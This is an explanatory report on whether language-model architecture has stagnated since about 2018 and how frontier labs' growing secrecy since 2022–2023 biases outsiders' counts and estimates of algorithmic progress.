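# Frontier-lab secrecy and the appearance of stagnation in language-model architecture

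## What does it mean to say that architecture has stagnated, and how could secrecy mislead us?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. Most of them keep their best models closed, which means that customers can send text in and get text back, but the parameters (the numbers the network has learned) stay on the company's machines. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, along with the layout of the network, which is needed to run the model.

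Most frontier labs no longer say how they build their closed models, so outsiders have to judge how fast language-model architecture is improving from open-weight models, published papers and occasional leaks. This evidence suggests that architecture has changed rather little since about 2018, but it would look much the same if labs were still inventing new designs and had stopped publishing them.

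### The transformer, and what counts as architecture

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of near-identical blocks. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes each block as having a self-attention layer, in which every token draws information from other tokens in the sequence, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Shortcuts around these layers and a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range make deep stacks trainable. After the last block, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Earlier designs such as the LSTM read text one token at a time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the transformer has the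 advantage of processing a whole sequence in parallel and connecting words that are far apart.

Architecture here means the design of the network itself, including its layers, form of attention and routing. In a mixture of experts, routing sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Switching to a mixture of experts is an architectural change, but filtering the training text better, making the network bigger or fine-tuning it afterwards is not. Many studies count both architecture and training procedures as "algorithmic progress", so their figures rarely isolate architecture.

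Researchers compare innovations in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An innovation's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has explained this gain in dollars, in a passage that the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. An innovation with a gain of 2 would achieve the same 40% for $5 million.

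The factor can vary with the compute budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function f, so that if the old method needs compute C, the new one needs C/f(C). When f grows with C, the innovation is scale-dependent. The transformer is the main example. Using the same study's experiments, the research group Epoch AI estimates the transformer's gain over the LSTM at 6.3 for runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 for runs thirty times larger.

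### The claim and the hypothesis behind it

To say that architecture has stagnated is to claim that useful new architectural ideas for language models now arrive more slowly, or matter less, than before. The claim is appealing partly because old and new models look alike. Raschka compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), notes how similar their structures are, and asks whether the field has merely been polishing the same foundations.

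*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer and its proper tuning, add up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure is an imperfect measure of architectural progress because it includes training procedures and leaves out the attention variants that made long inputs practical. The essay calls those variants probably very important but does not quantify their effect.

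In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared how much model recipes and data contributed to progress from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with various combinations of recipes and text collections typical of their time, then scored them on fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better recipes improved efficiency 3.7× and better data improved it 12×. The recipes came from open models and contained each year's publicly known tweaks, so the 3.7× measures public progress. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also warn that much architectural work made bigger runs possible, a benefit that an efficiency figure misses.

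A slow period may also be normal. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most other changes improved efficiency by less than 1.5× each. They infer that progress comes from rare architectural transitions with long periods of refinement between them, though they extrapolated the 72% from very small models to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. If they are right, the years since 2018 look like any other interval between transitions, and nobody can tell yet when it will end.

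The stagnation claim often draws on a more general idea, the fishing-out hypothesis, which holds that people find the best ideas in a field first, so each further gain takes more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made the best-known case for declining research productivity. It reports that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The interpretation is disputed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that a shortage of good ideas may be the wrong explanation for slowing productivity growth. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* points out that the conclusion depends heavily on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute steps. A research team that adds the same absolute amount every year will show a falling percentage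 growth rate even if it has not become worse at research.

Architecture can stagnate without fishing-out. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes his complaint that scaling led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas." On this account, the labs had stopped looking for ideas that were still there, so a renewed search could pay off quickly, whereas fishing-out implies that it would not.

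Forecasters care about the pace of new ideas because better software lets a lab reach a given capability with less compute, and therefore sooner. That pace is also relevant to whether AI systems that do AI research would set off a self-accelerating loop. The answer depends largely on the returns to research (how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once).

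### Disclosure as a selection problem

Economists ran into the same difficulty with patents. Wilson (2003), in *Are We Running out of New Ideas?*, notes that per head, American spending on research and development grew by 3.7% a year between 1953 and 2000, while patents grew by only 1.7%. Inventors might have been running short of ideas, or companies might have been patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Wilson cites surveys in which managers of research laboratories rated patents as less effective protection in 1994 than in 1983. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, had already described the general problem as a shrinking yardstick. If the relation between patents and inventions is changing, we can't tell from patent counts alone whether research faces diminishing returns.

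However, Griliches did not accept every explanation based on secrecy. One popular theory held that research had moved into industries that patent less and rely more on secrecy. The theory was sound, but Griliches calculated that this shift should have lowered patents per research dollar by only about 3%, far too little to account for the decline.

For language models the selection works as follows. An innovation enters the public record only if someone discloses it: the lab in a paper, a former employee, or a released model that outsiders can inspect. Let N be the number of innovations that labs first put to use in a given year, and s the share of them disclosed so far. The observed count is then

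O = N × s.

Suppose that labs really do adopt 20 useful innovations every year.

| Year | True count | Observed, constant share of 50% | Falling share | Observed, falling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 4 |

If labs consistently disclose half of their innovations, an outsider still gets the trend right. When the true count doubles from 20 to 40, the observed count doubles from 10 to 20. But if the true count is constant and the disclosed share falls from 80% to 20%, the outsider sees a 75% drop that never happened. A falling share can even hide real growth. If the true count doubles from 20 to 40 while the share falls by the same amount, the observed count drops from 16 to 8. So to argue that secrecy created a false slowdown, one must show that labs became more secretive during the period in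 question, not just that they are secretive.

Counting only the innovations disclosed "so far" can also mislead us. If labs introduce 20 innovations every year, and always disclose half in the year of first use and half two years later, an observer counting at the end of year 4 will find 20 innovations for each of years 1 and 2, but only 10 for each of years 3 and 4. A year later, the count for year 3 will have risen to 20, and years 4 and 5 will have 10 each. The two most recent years will always seem less innovative, even though the rate of innovation is constant.

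A plain count also treats all innovations as equal, and they are far from it. Griliches found that most patents are worth very little and that a small number carry the bulk of the value. Amodei describes something similar inside AI companies, in the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: frequent gains of about 1.2×, occasional ones of about 2×, and every once in a while one of about 10×. Now suppose that a lab publishes twelve innovations worth 1.2× each and keeps back one worth 10×. It has disclosed twelve of its thirteen ideas. If the gains simply multiply, the twelve together come to 8.9×, less than the one it kept. (Gains often do not simply multiply: Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9× for a package of changes whose separate gains had predicted 21.7×.)

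Labs have an incentive to hide their large advances. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosure, so valuable inventions are the most worth patenting. A research paper gives no such protection, and a lab that publishes a 10× idea lets its competitors use it.

Secrecy can distort measures of research effort as well as output. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy describes a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu that found growing research effort in machine learning had brought no visible increase in the rate of progress. The study measured effort by the number of distinct authors publishing on each topic, so a researcher who joins a frontier lab and stops publishing drops out of the count while continuing to work.

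### What a lab can hide

A lab can conceal a new idea, its use of an idea others have published, or the tuning that makes a known idea work. Concealing any of these can hide an efficiency gain, but only the first hides an invention.

Labs do pay for the search for new ideas. Long Yue (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, writes that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, in June 2026 to explore new architectures and develop the transformer further. The hire is evidence of effort, but outsiders can't learn from it what results the research has produced.

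Labs may adopt published ideas more often than they invent new ones, judging by open-weight models, whose architectures anyone can check. Raschka traces several of these models' features to earlier publications. The always-active "shared expert" in DeepSeek V3 goes back to a 2022 paper. Google's Gemma models limit most of their attention layers to a window of nearby tokens, an idea from 2020. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, uses a normalisation step from a 2023 paper on image models. If these models had been closed, outsiders would not have known that the labs had adopted these ideas. That would not have affected a count of inventions, since the ideas were already public, but it would have left outsiders unable to fully explain how much capability each lab got from its compute.

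Tuning is the hardest to see, because even a full description of the architecture can leave it out. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, was much worse for transformers than a more elaborate one called Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap with the right settings, and they acknowledge that similar "golden" settings might change their own results. Another example is the rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a mistaken rule in 2020, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth 3.7× at 2023 compute budgets, but for many models it is unclear which rule the developers followed. A lab that noticed the error early and kept quiet would have gained an advantage that grew with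 scale, without any new architecture.

Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, with two families of models that other groups trained in 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the commenter found no technique in its paper that obviously explained the difference. The essay's author replied that undisclosed methods or better tuning might explain it, but so might better data, because Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books.

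Silence can also make us imagine progress that hasn't happened, because a lab that has found nothing new is as quiet as one hiding a discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the public record of algorithmic optimisation, a wider field than architecture, shows no appreciable acceleration so far, although AI labs have often announced that they use their own AI tools to find efficiencies internally. The labs may be keeping large gains secret, or the gains they announce may be too small or too specific to have a measurable effect anywhere. On architecture itself, *At the base, the architecture wars are over* (2026) says that the closed flagship models are widely believed to follow the same broad recipe as the open ones, but this is hearsay. Amodei's remark in the 2025 passage, which mentions in passing that all of today's models use the basic transformer architecture,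 is stronger evidence.

The public record can also include ideas that don't work at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Academic groups mostly test at small scale. If a frontier lab tries a published idea in a large run and drops it, the lab has little reason to announce the failure. The idea stays in the literature as an advance, so anyone who measures progress by counting published ideas will overestimate it.

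## When did frontier labs stop describing their models, and how far has it gone?

Secrecy can create a false appearance of slowdown only if it increased during the period in question. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google did the same for PaLM in April 2022, but by May 2023 both companies had stopped disclosing the architecture of their largest models. The commonly claimed date for this change, around 2020, is therefore two or three years too early.

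### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The table shows what developers published about some well-known models at launch.

| Launch | Model | Developer | Size | Details of layers and attention | Downloadable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | No | No | No |
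| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google | No | No | No |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google | No | No | No |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Anthropic | No | No | No |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the number of layers, their width and the size of each attention head for eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 uses the same architecture as GPT-2, except that layers with ordinary attention alternate with layers in which each token draws only on a band of nearby positions. A competent outsider could have built a similar network from this description. But OpenAI never released the trained parameters, which may be why the start of the secrecy is sometimes dated to 2020.

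DeepMind and Google still published detailed descriptions of their models in 2022. DeepMind's paper on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, listed the model's layers, attention heads and learning rate alongside those of its predecessor, Gopher. Google's paper on PaLM described a network with 540 billion parameters and 118 layers. It also listed PaLM's changes to the standard transformer, such as running the attention and feedforward steps of each block in parallel.

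By the end of that year, OpenAI was disclosing less about its models. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of transformer designs, cites a paper for GPT-3 and breaks down the model's training text by source. Its entry for GPT-3.5, the series behind the first version of ChatGPT, gives a date of October 2022 and links to an OpenAI web page, but cites no paper.

The clear break came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned using human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Two months later, Google's report on PaLM 2 also withheld the model's size and architectural details, though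 Google did state that the largest PaLM 2 was smaller than the largest PaLM and used more training compute.

A lab can also announce an advance without revealing what it is. OpenAI developed infrastructure and optimisation methods that behaved very predictably as models grew. Its researchers could therefore forecast GPT-4's final loss (a measure of its error in predicting text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the curve

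L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is training compute and c is the error that would remain however much compute they used. But they did not describe the methods, and their graph measures compute in units in which GPT-4 equals 1, so nobody can read off the actual amount. Outsiders know that OpenAI had found something valuable, but they can't tell how much of it was architecture and how much was training procedure or tuning.

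OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the hidden work began well before the report appeared. Secrecy about flagship designs is a poor explanation for any apparent shortage of useful architectural ideas between 2018 and 2021, because the leading labs were still describing their flagship models then. It is a much more plausible explanation for any apparent slowdown from 2022 onwards.

### Why the labs went quiet

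Publication policies changed at about the same time. In February 2023, according to *The Washington Post*, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. A year later, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Albergotti wrote that the chief executive of one major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when asked whether the company planned to publish its discoveries.

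A Stanford policy manager told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The embargo only delays publication, but a paper that never passes the vetting stays out of the public record.

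Competition is the best-supported motive for secrecy. Albergotti attributes the change to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which turned language-model research into a commercial race. Patents have offered labs little protection. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* that the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla regards the transformer as the cautionary example. Google patented some aspects of it, but nobody pays Google for using it.

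The safety motive is harder to assess. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Less than a year later, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research but was holding back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Either motive would lead a lab to withhold capabilities research, so we can't tell from the withholding which one matters more.

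Some safety arguments for secrecy also apply to a model's parameters rather than its architecture. Albergotti cites David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, who warns that malicious users could download a model and disable its safety features. They would need the parameters to do that, not just a description of the layers. OpenAI published the architecture of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, so it evidently does not consider all architectural detail too dangerous to share. It could still believe that the details of its strongest models would help others build dangerous systems.

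Legal risk mainly explains why companies say so little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training text, and notes that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Knowing how many layers a model has would be far less useful to a copyright holder than knowing what text it was trained on. The index suggests that companies may withhold training compute figures because they see their investments in computing as a key advantage over competitors.

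### Measuring the decline

Counts of conference papers suggest a gentler decline that started earlier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers empirical papers at five AI conferences. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. These figures give the 2020 date some support, but they are shares, so they would fall if universities published more while companies published the same amount. They also cover AI research in general, including areas such as image recognition, rather than language-model design alone.

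The industry papers that still appear at these conferences are better documented than they used to be. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because companies publish code and data when these no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, the public record may be getting more thorough about the ideas that matter least to the companies.

In a 2026 preprint, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed at any time between 1998 and 2025. Xu Yue reports that they found 2,077 journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost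 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria.

These numbers are weak evidence about architecture. They exclude Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded and therefore not unicorns. This omission is serious because *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models. An AI unicorn also may not train language models, in which case it has no language-model architecture to disclose.

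The study also did not track blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told Xu Yue that many AI companies now release their research in these forms because peer review can take months or years. Including them would not fully fix the count, because the GPT-4 report would count as a publication despite revealing almost nothing about the network. Ghosh argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or parameters for others to check its results and build on them.

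For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, giving one point for each specified piece of information the company has disclosed. In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

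The last two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged in 2025. They introduced 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, making several of them stricter. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less.

The sample also changed. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out, and four others entered the index for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without these four newcomers, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

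Participation affects the scores too. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report on its own practices, often including information it had never published. These reports largely accounted for the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers compiled the missing reports themselves from public sources. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Mistral, one of the companies that stopped submitting, fell from 55 to 18.

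Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its flagship model, but in 2025 it gave no such figure. Wan and colleagues also find that fewer companies now describe the stages of training and the purpose of each.

For architecture, the individual indicators are more informative than the average, because most of the 100 cover other matters, such as water use, data workers' pay and protection for whistleblowers. Amazon scored 39 overall and DeepSeek 32, but DeepSeek earned three of the four points for information about the model itself and Amazon earned none. Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI also earned none of the four.

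A company can score zero for basic properties even if it has disclosed some of them, because the point requires disclosing all of them, including the model's size, components and architecture. Google, for instance, has stated that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture of experts, but not how many experts it has or how large they are. A label alone has also become less informative. Wan and colleagues note that architectures have moved away from the plain transformer over time, so they ask for more than a high-level description.

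Five of the 13 companies earned the point for describing their architecture in detail. The published scores imply that these were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. (Only IBM and Writer earned the point for inference benchmarks, so the four listed companies other than IBM, which each scored three out of four, must have earned every other point.) These five are also the only companies in the index with open-weight flagships, so none of the eight with closed flagships, including Anthropic, earned the architecture point.

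### The labs that still publish

A company may disclose much more about one model than another. In its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google lists the parameter counts of four open-weight models, split between the text network, the vocabulary and the component that processes images. It also states that five local-attention layers precede each global-attention layer, and gives the frequency settings each type uses to encode a token's position. Google launched Gemini 2.5 the same month without comparable information. According to Stanford HAI, the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments.

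Labs that release a model's parameters don't always explain the model well. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship of April 2025. Outsiders could inspect the network, but they had less information about how Meta had trained it or which alternatives it had tried.

Outsiders can see architecture mainly in open-weight models, so they depend on companies continuing to release them. In February 2024, Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier" among the big AI companies because it still made its research public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta's position then shifted. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models. Later reports described internal discussions about abandoning the largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and suggested that Meta's next generation would also be closed. By April 2026 Meta was planning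 to offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the best-known Chinese open-weight models, also showed signs of moving towards closed releases.

After DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, several other Chinese companies released model parameters too. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, partly because of DeepSeek's example. DeepSeek has also published new techniques, such as multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model keeps in memory about earlier tokens. Disclosure has therefore not fallen everywhere since 2023, and much more of the public record now comes from Chinese labs.

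Many of the labs that publish their architectures have far less compute than the leading closed labs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The architectures that outsiders can inspect therefore tend to come from labs with less opportunity to find or test innovations that help only at the largest scale.

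## Which measurements of progress depend on what labs publish?

Researchers measure the progress of language models in two main ways. They make a component estimate by measuring how much each known innovation improves compute efficiency and combining the results. They make an end-to-end estimate by comparing whole models to find how much less training compute a newer one needs to match an older one. An innovation that a lab keeps secret can't appear in a component estimate. An end-to-end estimate includes its effect, but only if outsiders know roughly how much compute the lab used, and closed labs rarely disclose that.

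### Adding up known innovations

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculated that nine years of better training methods had the same effect as using as much as 22,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues built their component estimate to explain this surprisingly large number. If it is correct, the known innovations of the period should have a similar combined effect.

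Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a tiny modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most parts made little difference. Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it improved efficiency 1.87×. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (a simple formula applied inside the feedforward network) gave 1.17×. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05×.

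When the researchers reversed four changes at once, the measured loss was only 1.33×, although the results from reversing each one separately had predicted 3.55×. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Old parts work better together, so swapping them in one at a time exaggerates the value of the new ones.

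The tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, accounted for a combined gain of 7.9×. Other papers provided estimates of about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenization. Multiplied together, these gains came to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found most of the missing factor by training models of different sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

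L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the model's error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), and its efficiency gain grows as C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer built to the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements to the architecture hardly changed the slope.

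Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. They attribute 352× to the original switch to transformers, 3.7× to the corrected rule for dividing compute between network size and training text, and 2.6× to everything else. The first two changes, which matter more at larger scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is about 3,360×, which leaves a gap of 6.5×. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference still gives a total of 6,930×, which would leave a gap of about 3×.

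Epoch AI points out that the curves are extrapolated to 10²³ operations, while the transformer experiments used at most 10¹⁸ and the LSTM experiments fewer than 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues tested how their total of 3,360× would change if the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, and found a range of 485× to 35,860×. The original 22,000× lies within this range, so the 6.5× gap may be an extrapolation error.

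Some of the gap could also come from innovations the study left out. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test methods that are "less widely known" or rarely appear in papers. But secret designs such as GPT-4's can't explain the gap, because the 22,000× figure comes from models whose developers disclosed their size and the amount of training text. Any unpublished know-how that contributed to the gap must have been behind models that were otherwise well documented, such as DeepMind's Gopher. The study also stops in 2023, so it covers little of the period in which most frontier labs have been secretive.

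Patel and Han tested public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Improving the recipes and the data separately produced gains that would multiply to 44×, but improving both together gave only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. This estimate excludes anything that closed labs did not publish.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more informal. In it, Steven Byrnes reaches the figure of less than 10× since 2018 by combining three rough numbers: 3× for mixture of experts, at most 1.5× for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and a guess of 2× for tricks they left out.

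The tally depends on which techniques Byrnes has heard of. He guessed 3× to 5× in an earlier version, but raised this to 10× after commenters pointed out more techniques, all of them public. If a few readers' comments about published work can double the estimate, it is weak evidence about unpublished work.

One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, when the field had produced more than 40. The comment, which Claude largely drafted, named 15 of these, all from the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They included multi-head latent attention, a much finer division of the model into experts, and a variant of the Muon optimiser, which adjusts a network's parameters during training. The commenter estimated Muon's gain at about 2× but gave no figures for the others. Several of those concern data or fine-tuning rather than architecture.

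One of the study's authors replied that these innovations were important but fell outside the study's period, which ended in mid-2023. That is a good defence of the study as an account of 2012 to 2023, but it doesn't justify using the study to claim that architecture has stagnated since then. The objection also depended on labs that still publish, because the commenter's list came from the DeepSeek and Kimi papers.

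### Comparing whole models

End-to-end estimates don't require a list of innovations. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from a standard formula for a model's error and added a term for the passage of time:

L = E + A / (N × e^(gY))^α + B / (D × e^(hY))^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. If g and h are positive, a later model has lower error with the same number of parameters and training tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at a yearly rate of g + h.

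They fitted variants of this formula to models that various groups had tested on text from Wikipedia and the *Wall Street Journal*-based Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8× a year. The published abstract gives a wide 90% interval for the halving time, about 2 to 22 months. The 22,000× figure comes from extending the trend across nine years, but no comparison within the data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

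Publication still affects which models can be measured. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models but could use only about 60% of them, because they needed each model's test error, date, parameter count and amount of training text. Some papers leave out even the parameter count. These requirements exclude GPT-4, however innovative its design.

The study does offer some evidence against early stagnation. When the researchers allowed the rate of progress to change at the start of 2018, they found no clear slowdown and, if anything, a slight acceleration. But they had too little data to detect modest changes, and the rate covers data quality and training procedures as well as architecture. Their method puts the transformer's advantage at 7.2×, or about 20% of all algorithmic gains on a logarithmic scale, compared with 72% in the component study.

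Frontier labs now report benchmark scores more often than results on those old collections of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the software. The slope k says how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. This means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

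To measure the slope k, the researchers needed several models of different sizes that shared a training recipe and had known compute. Only three families qualified, all open-weight LLaMA models from Meta. One family implied progress of 4× a year and another 20×, and the uncertainty ranged from 1× to 50×. The study also includes closed models, but its estimate of their software progress relies on the slope measured from open ones.

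A simpler approach is to choose a capability level and track the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach it. Ho and colleagues got rates from 2× to 400× a year this way. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate lasted a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

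Anson Ho, who led both studies, found in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI that the uncertainty ranges of existing estimates of progress together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year falls inside that range. A main reason for the spread is that researchers often don't know how much compute went into a model.

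As with counts of innovations, errors in estimates of training compute distort the trend more when they change over time than when they stay constant. If a lab trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations but outsiders estimate 10²⁵, the model will look twice as efficient as it is. If outsiders always estimate half the true figure, the yearly rate of improvement will still be right. But if their estimates are accurate in one year and half the true figure three years later, they will overstate the yearly gain by a factor of 1.26.

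Labs can also use compute that outsiders overlook. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. Anyone who left out the larger model's compute would record an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues tried to remove distilled models from their 2025 data, but labs often don't disclose distillation. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5.

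These errors make progress look faster, but secrecy can also make it look slower. Researchers have to leave out any model whose compute they can't estimate. If labs disclose the least about their most efficient models, the estimated rate of progress will be too low.

### When labs differ

The formula in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

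If the labs with the most training text also have the best undisclosed methods, their models perform well for both reasons, but researchers have data only on the amount of text. Their analysis will attribute too much of the performance to the extra text and too little to improvements over time. If labs with better methods use less text, the analysis will overstate progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the quality of methods and the amount of text reduced the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

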